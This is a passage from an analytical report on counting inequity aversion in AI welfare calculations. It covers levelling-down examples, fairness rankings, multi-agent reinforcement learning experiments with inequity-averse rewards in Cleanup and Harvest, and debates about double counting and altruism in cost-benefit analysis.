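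The period over which the AI measures payoffs matters too. Suppose Ann gets 10 this year and nothing next year, while Ben gets nothing this year and 10 next year. If the AI scores each year separately, their utilities sum to −1.65 each year. Over both years together, Ann and Ben have 10 each, so there is no inequality to penalize and the sum is 20. Schmidt and Wichardt use income, which suits comparisons between countries but counts a student and a retired person as poor whatever their lifetime resources. The experiments that supply α and β mostly concern small sums given to strangers in a laboratory, so applying the same values to incomes or whole lives is a considerable extrapolation.

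When payoff means income, the formula can count economic growth as a loss if growth raises inequality. Koster (2023) estimates that a 1 percent rise in average income in Amsterdam goes with a rise of 0.25 to 0.48 percent in the Gini coefficient. The estimated effect of higher average income on welfare varies greatly with the model and is negative in some plausible cases. In Schmidt and Wichardt's formula, growth lowers welfare if (α + β) · G · (1 + ε) is greater than 1, where ε is the percentage rise in G for each 1 percent rise in average income. With ε at 0.48 and a Gini coefficient of 0.5, growth lowers welfare only if α + β exceeds 1.35. The meta-analysis does not support an average that high, but the Blanco estimates do.

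Whether the AI withholds Ann's treatment can also depend on the scale of Ben's utility, which we cannot infer from his choices. If every term in Ben's utility were half as large, option A would score 6.85 − 4.25 = 2.6 and rank above "nobody gets anything".

Levelling down results from the Fehr-Schmidt formula, not from social preferences in general. In the Charness-Rabin model, people value the total payoff and the lowest payoff, so an extra unit for Ann never lowers anyone's utility, and an AI that adds up these utilities can never raise its total by destroying that unit. The model also favours equal shares less than Fehr-Schmidt does. If both of its weights are one half, options A and B each score 10, so the AI has no reason to prefer either.

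### Social rankings for people who care about others' shares

Some welfare economists avoid the problem of scale by measuring a person's situation in goods. They ask what equal amount everyone would have to receive for this person to be exactly as well off as now. That amount, the person's egalitarian equivalent, depends only on how the person ranks outcomes, so doubling or halving Ben's utility leaves his unchanged. Treibich (2019), in *Welfare Egalitarianism with Other-Regarding Preferences*, studies people who care about average consumption as well as their own, and characterizes the rankings that give full priority to whoever has the lowest egalitarian equivalent.

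Levelling down can still happen when the worst-off person gets full priority, and can even become more likely. Suppose a third option gives Ann 10 and Ben 4. With an α of 0.24, the estimate from individual choices, Ben is as well off as if both had 2.56, so 2.56 is his egalitarian equivalent. Option B gives each of them 4, so a ranking by the lowest egalitarian equivalent puts B first, even though Ann gets 6 units less than under the third option and Ben gets nothing extra. The sum, with the same α and a β of 0.37, puts the third option first, by 10.34 to 8. In a case like this, full priority for the worst-off person leads to levelling down whenever α is above 0, while the sum does so only when α + β is above 1.

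The main safeguards in this literature are limits on the preferences that the ranking has to handle. Calo-Blanco (2022), in *Fairness and unequal productive skills among other-regarding individuals*, ranks combinations of consumption and working time for people who differ in skill and who care about average consumption. Two of the conditions restrict how much other people's consumption can matter:

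- Limited Envy requires that a person can be exactly as well off as now even when everyone else has the highest possible consumption, given a suitable amount of consumption and work.
- Boundedness requires that a person with some consumption and some free time prefers that situation to any in which they consume nothing or work all the time.

Boundedness excludes the case in which Ben, with 1 to Ann's 10, would rather both had nothing. The Fehr-Schmidt formula violates boundedness when α and the gap are both large enough. Boundedness does not help Ann in option A, because Ben's payoff there is already 0. It also allows smaller acts of levelling down, since Ben may still be better off if Ann's 10 falls to 6.

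Calo-Blanco then imposes four principles on the ranking itself:

- Strong Pareto applies the Pareto principle to people's complete preferences, including what they think of average consumption.
- Consistency allows the planner to ignore a group whose members have the same consumption and work in both outcomes, provided that the group's average consumption matches society's.
- Priority Among Equals favours reducing the gap in well-being between two people with the same preferences, if everyone else is indifferent.
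- Stand-Alone Laissez-Faire holds that people with equal skills need no redistribution if each is as well off as they would be choosing their own working hours, free of any effect from other people's consumption.

Together these principles give priority to the person with the lowest well-being. A person's well-being is measured by the smallest skill that would make them as well off as they are now if their consumption equalled the average. Priority Among Equals is a fairness principle that the planner supplies, and the original proposal claimed to need no such principle. Combining it with people's own dislike of inequality may also count the same inequality twice in the ranking.

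Benoit Decerf and Martin Van der Linden took a different approach in 2016. They require that people never unanimously prefer to destroy extra resources, and prove that, for the preferences they consider, this requirement is closely tied to being able to divide any extra resources so that everyone gains. Fehr-Schmidt preferences meet the requirement because dividing the extra resources equally raises everyone's payoff and leaves the gaps between payoffs unchanged. But the requirement protects only goods that can be divided, so it doesn't protect Ann's treatment, which can't be.

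Their stronger protection comes from keeping dislike of inequity out of the equality principle. As Calo-Blanco reports, Decerf and Van der Linden argue that only principles of efficiency, such as Pareto, should use people's preferences about others, so that the ranking does not reward extremely antisocial attitudes. The equality principle then concerns resources. Such a ranking first compares how much the person with least has and, if there is a tie, how much the person with the next least has. It ranks 10 for Ann and 4 for Ben above 4 each, because Ben has the same amount in both and Ann has more in the first. Calo-Blanco replies that people sometimes deserve compensation for caring about others' positions, for example when social norms have unfairly shaped what they care about.

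Decerf and Van der Linden show that some rankings that treat equality in this way do not depend on people's attitudes to others. For Ann and Ben, such a ranking places option B above option A because Ben has 4 instead of 0, and would do so even if neither minded the gap.

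## Inequity aversion as a reward for cooperating AI agents

So far this report has used the Fehr-Schmidt formula to describe people whose shares an AI decides. Computer scientists have also made the formula part of the reward that AI agents learn from. Some of these agents cooperate where selfish ones fail. This doesn't show that the proposal works, because the researchers use inequity aversion to change what agents do, then judge the results by other measures.

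The agents learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive numerical rewards and gradually repeat the actions that bring more reward. When each agent learns only from its own reward, a group can get stuck in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by not cooperating but all lose if nobody cooperates. A designer can try to prevent this with an intrinsic reward, a term added to the reward from the environment. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used inequity aversion as that term in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

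The team at the AI company DeepMind considered rewarding every agent for the group's total instead, but had three reasons not to. They wanted to learn how cooperation can arise among separate individuals, and a shared reward avoids that question by giving every agent the same goal. An agent rewarded for the total also gets credit for successes it had no part in, which makes learning harder as the group grows. And in realistic settings, a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards.

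### From a single division to a stream of rewards

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs once, after everyone has received them. In a game that lasts 1,000 steps, agents earn rewards at different moments, so a comparison at any single step would mostly show who had just eaten. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade over time. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write agent i's smoothed reward at step t as

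eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the reward from the environment. The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. The agent then learns from

r̂ᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

where N is the number of agents and the sums run over all the others. The two penalties are those of the original formula, except that they now apply at every step.

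The penalties are larger than they look because they recur at every step. In Demir and colleagues' experiments, γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.9, so a smoothed reward loses about 11 percent of its value per step. Suppose five agents have equal smoothed rewards and one of them eats an apple worth 1. Its lead is 1 at first, then 0.89, then 0.79, and if no one eats again, the leads add up to about 9.2 over all steps. The total penalty is 9.2β for the eater and 9.2α/4, or 2.3α, for each of the other four. In a single division of money, the penalty for the same lead would be only β for the person ahead.

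### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the reward in two grid games with five agents, each of which sees only the area around it. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it eats.

Cleanup is a public goods problem. Waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples in a separate field. Above a certain level of waste no apples grow, and every game starts just above that level. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no reward and takes the agent away from the apples. Each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay there, no apples grow.

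In the game Harvest, agents share a stock of apples that regrows. The chance that an empty spot regrows an apple in a given step rises with the number of uneaten apples nearby, from zero with none to 0.5 percent with one, 2 percent with two and 5 percent with three or more. A group that strips a patch bare loses it for the rest of the game, but each agent gains in the short run by eating as fast as it can.

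In both games, an agent can also fine another by hitting it with a beam. The agent using the beam loses 1 unit of payoff and the target loses 50. Nobody receives these units, so each fine reduces the total payoff by 51. The fine resembles the punishment in the public goods experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, where players could pay to punish each other.

To confirm that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate and others to defect, and compared their rewards. In Harvest, for example, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. They found that everyone gets more reward when all cooperate than when all defect, but that an individual can still gain by defecting.

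### What the 2018 experiments found

Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward rose well above that of selfish agents. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat.

Guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it. A simplified calculation in the paper's supplement helps to explain why. Suppose that in the short run each defector earns d and each cooperator earns a smaller amount c, and that x of the N agents cooperate. A defector is then ahead of the cooperators only, so its guilt penalty is

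β · (d − c) · x/N

When few agents cooperate, the penalty is small and defecting still brings more reward than cooperating. Hughes and colleagues concede that agents with the guilt term are "quite exploitable", since selfish agents can eat the apples while the others clean.

The envy term did nothing for Cleanup, because fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, by contrast, envy helped a great deal and guilt only a little. One agent with the envy term was enough to sustain the apples for all five. It fined agents that got ahead of it by overeating, and they learned to hold back. The group ate far more apples than selfish agents did, but lost much of the gain to fines.

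A further test delayed the intrinsic reward, so that an agent received the penalty for a gap in rewards some time after the gap opened. The benefit disappeared in both games. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the penalty works as an early warning. The damage from overeating or neglecting the river comes much later, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting it to its cause. A gap in rewards opens at once, so the agent can still link the penalty to what it did. On this account, inequality is useful to the designer as a sign of coming harm, and the explanation would be the same if inequality did not matter in itself.

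Hughes and colleagues also built small two-player games modelled on laboratory experiments. In one, an agent could give away apples from its own store, and agents with the guilt term did so. In another, the agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other agent's uneaten apples, without gaining anything itself. Selfish agents never pressed it, but agents with the envy term did. This is levelling down, learned by the agents rather than chosen by a planner.

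Hughes and colleagues tried many values of α and β and kept those that worked best, an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. This α is more than ten times the average human estimate in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, and the β is less than a sixth of the human average. The comparison is inexact because the games count each gap repeatedly. With Demir and colleagues' rate of fading, a β of 0.05 lowers an agent's reward by about 0.46 per apple, which is close to the human range, but the same adjustment moves α further from it.

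If the same values described people's welfare, they would favour levelling down far more strongly than any of the human estimates do. Giving the richest person one more unit would lower the sum of utilities by 4.05, even if each gap counted only once.

### Agents with unequal abilities

The 2018 agents were identical, so when one had more than another, it had usually behaved differently. Demir and colleagues examine what happens when some agents earn more for doing the same thing. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence. Cooperating means staying silent. The table shows the payoffs as negative years in prison.

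| | Both cooperate | Only the first offender defects | Only the repeat offender defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offender | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Repeat offender | −6 | −8 | −5 | −7 |

If the first offender cooperates, the repeat offender gains 1 by defecting. The Fehr-Schmidt penalties raise this gain to 1 + 3α. When both cooperate, the repeat offender is 5 behind and has a utility of −6 − 5α. Defecting narrows the gap to 2 and gives the repeat offender a utility of −5 − 2α. Stronger envy therefore gives the repeat offender more reason to betray a cooperating partner. When both cooperate, the first offender also loses 5β for being ahead, even though that lead doesn't come from any misconduct.

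Demir and colleagues propose comparing agents by how well each is doing within its own range. They take an agent's smoothed reward, subtract its lowest value so far, and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest values. In the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners score 0.67 when they cooperate, so there is no gap to penalize. A prisoner who defects against a cooperator scores 1, and the cooperator scores 0. The repeat offender's gain from defecting becomes 1 − β, so the penalty now discourages defection.

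Each agent also now gets its own multiplier for the social penalties, which the designer can set higher for agents with more influence on the environment. Agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards at every step. Each agent sees how well the agents near it are doing and relies on them for older information about the rest.

To test this, Demir and colleagues changed two games so that half the agents earned 0.5 per item and half earned 1.5. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent. Selfish agents took every coin they could, and their average return fell to about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation. With the modified reward, both agents learned faster, and they learned to take only their own coins.

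The other game was a version of Harvest with ten agents, in which the beam removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the penalty for being behind was so large that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. A related method, which rewards agents for keeping a target ratio between their own and others' rewards, led the low earners to aim their beams at the high earners. With the modified versions of both methods, the two types harvested side by side, returns were higher, and the apples lasted longer.

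These gains come from ten training runs per method and appear as clear differences between learning curves. The modified agents had all three changes at once, so the comparison does not show how much the new way of measuring gaps contributes alone. The designers also chose the multipliers by hand, using 12 for the high earner and 4 for the low earner in Coins.

Unequal starting positions also cause problems. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) placed two of four agents near the apples and two farther away. They compared several training methods, including their own, which trains each agent on both its own return and the group's average. When the two goals conflict, their method improves whichever is lower without reducing the other. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns.

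| What the agents learned from | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average return | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own return only | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Kim and Sycara's method | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents failed to learn the task, and their returns were about as unequal as those of selfish agents. In Harvest, their returns were the most equal of all, but low. Kim and Sycara's agents had almost as equal returns in Harvest and earned considerably more. The Gini coefficient in these games can be low because every agent did badly.

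### Combining altruism with fairness

Inequity aversion gives an agent no reason to increase everyone's reward by the same amount, because doing so leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Several later designs therefore also reward the agent for how much others get.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine altruism and fairness in one formula. One parameter sets how much weight an agent gives the other's return relative to its own, and a second sets how strongly it prefers equal returns. The formula uses returns from the current step onward instead of past rewards. In a two-agent version of Cleanup where cleaning failed half the time, these agents together earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and 0.18 for agents trained on the group's average reward. Both agents cleaned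 in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion. In Harvest, agents using the combined formula earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.43 for inequity-averse agents.

Wei and colleagues then varied the parameters separately. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning. A stronger preference for equality changed how evenly the agents shared the work and the apples, but hardly affected the total amount of cleaning. The experiment had only two agents, and so at most one free rider, and cooperation is harder in larger groups.

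Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents in Cleanup. Each agent maximizes the logarithm of its own expected return plus a fraction of the logarithms of the others' expected returns. Logarithms give more weight to a gain for an agent that has little. With the fraction set to 1, so all agents shared the same goal, the group ate about 120 apples per game. A group trained to maximize the plain sum of returns ate about 40, and its Gini coefficient was near 0.8 because only two of the seven agents learned to harvest.

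The agents trained on the sum thus did worse even when measured by that sum. Xu and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples gets rewards that have little to do with its own actions, so it settles on a poor routine during training. Full altruism had a similar drawback. With one of their two algorithms, agents did best when the fraction was 0.7 and worst when it was 1.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of the 2018 design. The researchers designed agents that don't need to see one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its situation, then applies that prediction to the other agents' situations. An agent can also add an estimate of what another is about to earn. The researchers compared these agents with ones that saw the true rewards, including inequity-averse agents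 of the 2018 type, and trained each design eight times.

The older design did poorly. In a five-agent Cleanup, a strong penalty on being ahead made agents stop eating apples, because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. In a seven-agent Harvest, a fine again reduced the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the group's total return averaged −1,935.

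In Cleanup, purely benevolent agents, whose reward rises with the others' average, ate the most apples in total, 1,530 per game. The two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest got nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated both the others' rewards and their prospects ate about 12 percent fewer apples in total, but each ate roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning.

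Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, a geometric mean that drops sharply when anyone has close to nothing. It was 270 for the inequity-averse group and 70 for the benevolent one. But when agents could see only part of the map, their estimates of one another's prospects became misleading, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed.

Language models face the same dilemmas without an inequity-aversion term in their training. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests current models in more open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where each agent sees only its own apple rewards. In Cleanup, the agents cleaned actively at first but increasingly left the work to others. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return and one of the most even distributions, but no model fully resolved either dilemma.

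### A motive for agents and a measure of welfare

These experiments show that inequity aversion can motivate AI agents to cooperate. The proposal assumes that the sum of people's inequity-averse utilities measures how good an outcome is, including how fair it is, and that assumption needs different evidence.

Hughes and colleagues scored their agents mainly by collective return, which is the sum of the rewards from the environment (apples minus fines). The penalties for envy and guilt affect what the agents learn but are not part of this score, so a group could have a high collective return while every agent suffered large penalties at every step. The researchers assessed fairness separately, using a measure of equality defined as 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The proposal to count people's aversion to inequity as part of their welfare was meant to make a separate measure of fairness unnecessary.

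In the games, each agent maximizes its own inequity-averse reward, whereas a welfarist AI would maximize the sum of everyone's utilities. This difference also matters because the disaster in Mohamed and colleagues' Harvest came from agents acting separately. A planner maximizing the sum of their inequity-averse utilities would not have chosen it, since an outcome in which nobody eats or fines anyone scores 0, well above −1,935. So how well inequity aversion works as a motive for separate agents is not evidence for or against using it to measure welfare.

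Benevolent agents can also produce a worse outcome once inequity aversion is counted. Suppose five people received the shares that the five benevolent agents produced in Cleanup. The poorest gets 0 and the richest gets 510, a third of the 1,530 total. If the other three get 340 each, the least unequal split these figures allow, the gaps over all pairs add up to 2,040. The Fehr-Schmidt formula divides this by 4 for five people, giving a total loss of 510 · (α + β). With α + β at 0.80, the meta-analysis average, the sum of utilities is 1,122. The more even group ate about 1,350 apples and, with no gaps to subtract, scores about 1,350. A planner who counted inequity aversion would prefer the more even group whenever α + β is above about 0.35.

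Whether that verdict is right depends on whether the formula describes fairness correctly. The training experiments cannot settle this, because they show only that one reward produced 1,530 apples and another produced equal shares. Someone who cares only about the total would choose the first result, but Mohamed and colleagues use Nash welfare and the poorest agent's return because they think the total leaves something out.

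Demir and colleagues' correction improves the agents' motives but would make inequity aversion a worse measure of people's welfare. It compares each agent with its own best and worst results, which stops the low earners from attacking cooperators. If we judged people's welfare the same way, someone who has 10 out of a possible 10 would count as equal to someone who has 2 out of a possible 2. This would hide the disadvantage that Sen meant to expose with his example of the disabled person.

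Even motives drawn from human data would not settle the question. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, observe that designers usually choose the strength of a social reward by hand, and try to estimate it from people's responses instead. They used a study in which 40 participants chose between a safe payoff and a gamble, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well, and rated their happiness. They calculated a guilt weight of 1.118 from the extra unhappiness participants reported when their own choice had hurt the partner. Artificial agents with this weight chose the safe option 45.9 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4 percent.

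The estimate is weak. Its standard error is 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt at all, and each version of the agents had only one training run. The selfish agents chose the safe option only 10 percent of the time and had the highest total return, 22.7 compared with 18.4 for the agents with the human-derived weight. Mehta and Shah prefer the second group because it behaves more like people. Similarity to people is a reasonable standard for a model of human behaviour, but an AI that divides goods between Ann and Ben needs a standard for outcomes. Some designers choose one directly. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) train agents on a welfare function that favours whoever has least.

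## Whether inequality gets counted twice

A designer can make an AI favour the worse off by choosing a welfare function that gives extra weight to their gains. If people's utilities also include their aversion to inequity, the same inequality lowers the welfare score in two ways, which looks like double counting. People also use that term for two other objections. One is that some people's shares count several times because other people care about them. The other is that a wish for "whatever is fair overall" already contains an answer to the question the AI is supposed to settle.

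### A welfare function that already favours the worse off

Suppose Ann gets 8 and Ben gets 2, and both have an α and a β of 0.2. The gap of 6 lowers each person's utility by 1.2, to 6.8 for Ann and 0.8 for Ben. We can compare scoring rules by finding the equal share that the AI would judge just as good as the split of 8 and 2. The lower that share is, the more of the total the AI would give up for equality.

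| What the AI adds up | Score of 8 and 2 | Equal share judged just as good |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 10 | 5 |
| Square roots of payoffs | 4.24 | 4.5 |
| Inequity-averse utilities | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Square roots of inequity-averse utilities | 3.50 | 3.07 |

The square root expresses the planner's priority for people who have little. With that priority alone, the AI would sacrifice 1 of the 10 units to make the shares equal. With inequity aversion alone, it would sacrifice 2.4 units. With both, it would sacrifice almost 3.9, more than the other two amounts combined. This happens because inequity aversion lowers Ann and Ben's average utility from 5 to 3.8 but leaves the difference between them at 6, and the square root penalizes a given difference more when the average is lower.

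Combining inequity-averse utilities with a welfare function that favors the worse off also makes levelling down more likely. With α + β at 0.4, one more unit for Ann raises the plain sum of utilities by 0.6, and it always raises the sum of square roots of payoffs. But when the AI adds square roots of inequity-averse utilities, and Ben has 2, raising Ann's payoff above 9.5 lowers the score. Ben's utility is then so low that his small extra loss outweighs her gain. Daruvala and co-authors found a similar effect in an experiment where people chose between hypothetical societies. They estimated participants' aversion to inequality and concern for relative standing, then used the results in a utilitarian welfare function. The social value of extra income could turn negative, even at incomes far from extreme.

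A designer can reply that the two adjustments rest on different reasons. *Well-Being and Equity*, by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, defends prioritarianism, the view that a change in well-being matters more morally when it affects someone who is worse off. This view concerns how well off Ben is, regardless of the gap between him and Ann. Ben's distress at being behind is part of what makes him badly off. Similarly, a hospital that counts a patient's pain as a harm and then gives the patient priority for being in a bad state has not counted the pain twice.

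Research on taxation also separates the two. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2023) distinguish a government's own aversion to inequality from its citizens' social preferences. Støstad and Cowell, in *Inequality as an Externality*, find that inequality's effects on people's welfare can change the best tax policy in ways that standard welfare weights cannot capture. For example, a planner who only gives extra weight to Ben's gains would never level down, because Ben gains nothing from it, but a planner who counts Ben's relief at the smaller gap might.

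In other cases the two reasons lead to the same choice. Stark, Jakubek and Falniowski compare a utilitarian planner with a Rawlsian one, who puts the worst-off person first, when taxes and transfers waste some income. The planners normally disagree about how much to redistribute, but they agree if people's utilities include a strong enough distaste for low relative income.

The Fehr-Schmidt formula shows this result in a simple case. Suppose Ann has 8, Ben has 2, and half of every unit taken from Ann is lost in transfer to Ben. An AI that maximizes the sum of payoffs leaves the shares as they are, while a Rawlsian AI makes transfers until each has 4. Each unit taken from Ann lowers the total payoff by 0.5 and narrows the gap by 1.5, so it raises the sum of inequity-averse utilities if α + β is above one third. If α + β is 0.4, an AI that maximizes this sum also makes transfers until each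 has 4. A designer who wants the AI to put the worst off first may therefore find that summing inequity-averse utilities already does so.

Using both adjustments is a mistake when they come from the same evidence. Suppose a survey finds that people consider 4.5 each as good as 8 and 2, and the designer chooses the square root to match. If the respondents answered that way because they dislike inequity, the square root already reflects that dislike, and adding α and β would count it again.

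Inequity aversion also creates a technical problem, because it often makes utilities negative, and negative numbers have no real square root or logarithm. With payoffs of 8 and 2, Ben's utility falls below zero once his α exceeds one third, and the average α in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is 0.47.

Rules that multiply utilities can give absurd results, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Suppose Ann gets 9 while Ben and Cara get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's average parameters give them utilities of about 6.2, −3.8 and −3.8, and the product is about 90. If each gets 3, the product is 27, so an AI that maximizes the product would give everything to Ann.

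Adding a constant to every utility can keep them all positive, but the result then depends on the size of the constant. If the designer adds 10 to Ann's and Ben's utilities before taking square roots, the equal share that counts as just as good as a split of 8 and 2 rises from 3.07 to about 3.63.

### Shares that count through other people

A person's payoff can also affect the score through someone else's utility. If Ann gets 8 and Ben gets 2, one more unit for Ben adds 1.4 to the sum of their utilities. Of that, 0.2 comes from Ann's utility, because her lead over Ben shrinks.

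The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), he imagines a utilitarian community in which many people love a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. Suppose a good that only one person can have is worth 10 to Sarah and 12 to Ben, and five of Sarah's admirers would each gain 1 if she got it. The good goes to Ben if only his and Sarah's gains count (12 to 10), but to Sarah if her admirers' gains count too (15 to 12).

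Dworkin argues that utilitarianism owes its appeal to treating people as equals, since it weighs everyone's preferences equally. A constitution that openly gave Sarah's preferences double weight would lose that appeal. Counting her admirers' wishes has much the same effect, even though the rule looks neutral, so Dworkin concludes that a utilitarian should leave such preferences out.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replies that nobody's preferences are counted twice, and that ignoring the admirers' wishes would count them too little. Dworkin answers that preferences differ from votes, because someone who votes for Sarah's success uses up that vote, while reporting an extra preference in her favour takes no weight away from their other preferences. He concedes that he meant "double counting" to summarize his argument, "not to make it".

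Dworkin argues that counting these preferences involves a contradiction. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, and so must oppose the Nazi theory that Jewish people's preferences should count for less. He thinks the utilitarian cannot also have a duty to help satisfy a Nazi's preference for that outcome.

This is less clearly a contradiction. A utilitarian can think a theory is false and still hold that its supporters are worse off when they don't get what they want. Kaplow and Shavell take this position on fairness, rejecting it as a principle but counting people's taste for it. The position is consistent, but it makes what Sarah and Ben receive depend on how popular they are.

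Inequity aversion is more impartial than love of Sarah if everyone has the same α and β. A unit for Ben then counts for more because he has less, and a unit for Ann would count for more if they swapped payoffs. With people's actual parameters, Dworkin's worry returns, because what Ann can expect from the AI depends on how envious Ben is. If Ann's β is 0.2 and Ben's α is 0, one more unit for Ann raises the sum by 0.8. If Ben's α is 4, the highest value in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, the same unit lowers the sum by 3.2.

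### When concern for others cancels out

Cost-benefit analysis compares what people would pay for a project with what it costs, and economists have long debated whether to include what people would pay to benefit others. These amounts can be large. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

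Bergstrom's main example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. The larger apartment has a study worth $100 a month to Alice and a lounge worth $100 a month to Bob. Each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have their room. The benefits seem to total $300, which is more than the extra rent. But if they split the extra rent evenly, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each loses $25 and is also sorry about the other's loss, so both are worse off. The $300 includes Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge but leaves out her regret at his share of the rent.

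In Bergstrom's version with utilities, each person's full utility is their own private utility plus half of the other's. If the extra rent is c, each has a private gain of 100 − c/2, and each person's full utility changes by

1.5 × (100 − c/2)

Altruism makes the gain or loss 50% larger, but it cannot turn a loss into a gain. The couple should take the apartment only if the extra rent is below $200, the sum of their private values.

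Bergstrom extends this to altruists who care about how well off others are, as those people themselves judge it. If a project's private benefits add up to more than its cost, the cost can be shared in a way that leaves everyone better off. This can also be possible when the private benefits don't exceed the cost, because an altruist may accept a private loss for the sake of someone else's larger gain. But suppose that, counting altruism, no redistribution of private goods would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Then, under some technical conditions, private values alone are enough to tell whether society should consider providing more or less of a public good.

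Paul Milgrom, another economist, also held that the right measure is the sum of private values. Michael Hanemann disagreed, arguing that altruism is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other. Bergstrom's example answers part of this objection, because Alice's concern for Bob is legitimate but applies to his costs as well as his benefits.

In *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, Johansson and Kriström (2021) show how a survey can mix altruism into its measure of private value. If everyone pays exactly what a project is worth to them, nobody ends up better or worse off, so an altruist has no gain to others to add to their private value. Many surveys instead ask whether people would accept a project if everyone paid the same amount. In one calculation, the project is privately worth 198 to an altruist and 394 to a second person. The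 altruist would vote for it at any price up to about 264, because the second person would still be paying less than the project is worth to them. The survey would therefore overstate the altruist's private value by a third.

An AI that adds utilities avoids this mistake if Alice's utility reflects Bob's costs as well as his benefits. Suppose each of n people gives everyone else's private utility the same weight, a. The sum of full utilities is then 1 + a(n − 1) times the sum of private utilities, so if a is positive, the AI ranks outcomes as it would if nobody were altruistic. If people care about some more than others, each person's private utility gets a weight of 1 plus the sum of the weights others give it. Sarah's weight is then high, and someone nobody cares about has a weight of 1.

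### Why concern about gaps does not cancel out

Aversion to inequity can change the ranking even when everyone has the same α and β. Suppose one option gives Ann 8 and Ben 2, and another gives them 4 each. The payoffs total 10 and 8, so the unequal option ranks first. If each person gives the other's payoff half the weight of their own, the scores become 15 and 12, and the ranking stays the same. If each is instead averse to inequity, with α and β both equal to 0.2, the scores are 7.6 and 8, and the equal option ranks first. Uniform altruism multiplies every score by the same number, whereas inequity aversion lowers only the score of the unequal option.

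Envy also violates Bergstrom's assumption that nobody's full utility falls when someone else's private utility rises. Suppose Ann and Ben start with 4 each, and a project raises Ann's payoff to 9 and Ben's to 4.1. Both gain privately, and if they were altruists of Bergstrom's kind, both would welcome the project. But if Ben is envious, with an α of 0.2, his full utility falls from 4 to 3.12. In the 2006 version, Bergstrom limits the case for private values to concern that respects other people's private preferences, and Ben's concern about the gap does not.

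A closer comparison is paternalistic altruism, Johansson and Kriström's term for concern about one aspect of someone's life, such as their health, whatever that person wants. If Alice cares only about Bob's safety, charging Bob for a safety device does not reduce her pleasure that he has it, so her concern is a benefit on top of the private values. The economist Michael Jones-Lee, whose work Bergstrom discusses, found that when altruists focus on safety, the right measure of benefit lies between private values alone and private values plus all altruistic ones.

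People who dislike inequity care about other people's payoffs, which are one aspect of those people's lives. Ann's and Ben's payoffs do not include the losses they suffer from the gap between them, so adding those losses does not count anything twice.

### Preferences for whatever is fair overall

Some people may want an outcome simply because it is the fairest one. Suppose Cara wants the AI to achieve the highest possible overall score, whichever outcome that turns out to be. Her utility then includes k times the AI's total score, W. If P is the sum of everything else in people's utilities, then

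W = P + kW, so W = P/(1 − k)

If k is 0.5, every outcome's score doubles, so Cara's preference doesn't change how the AI ranks the outcomes. If k is 1, the equation has no solution unless P is 0. If five people each have a k of 0.25, their weights add up to 1.25 and W equals −4P, so the AI would rank the outcomes in reverse.

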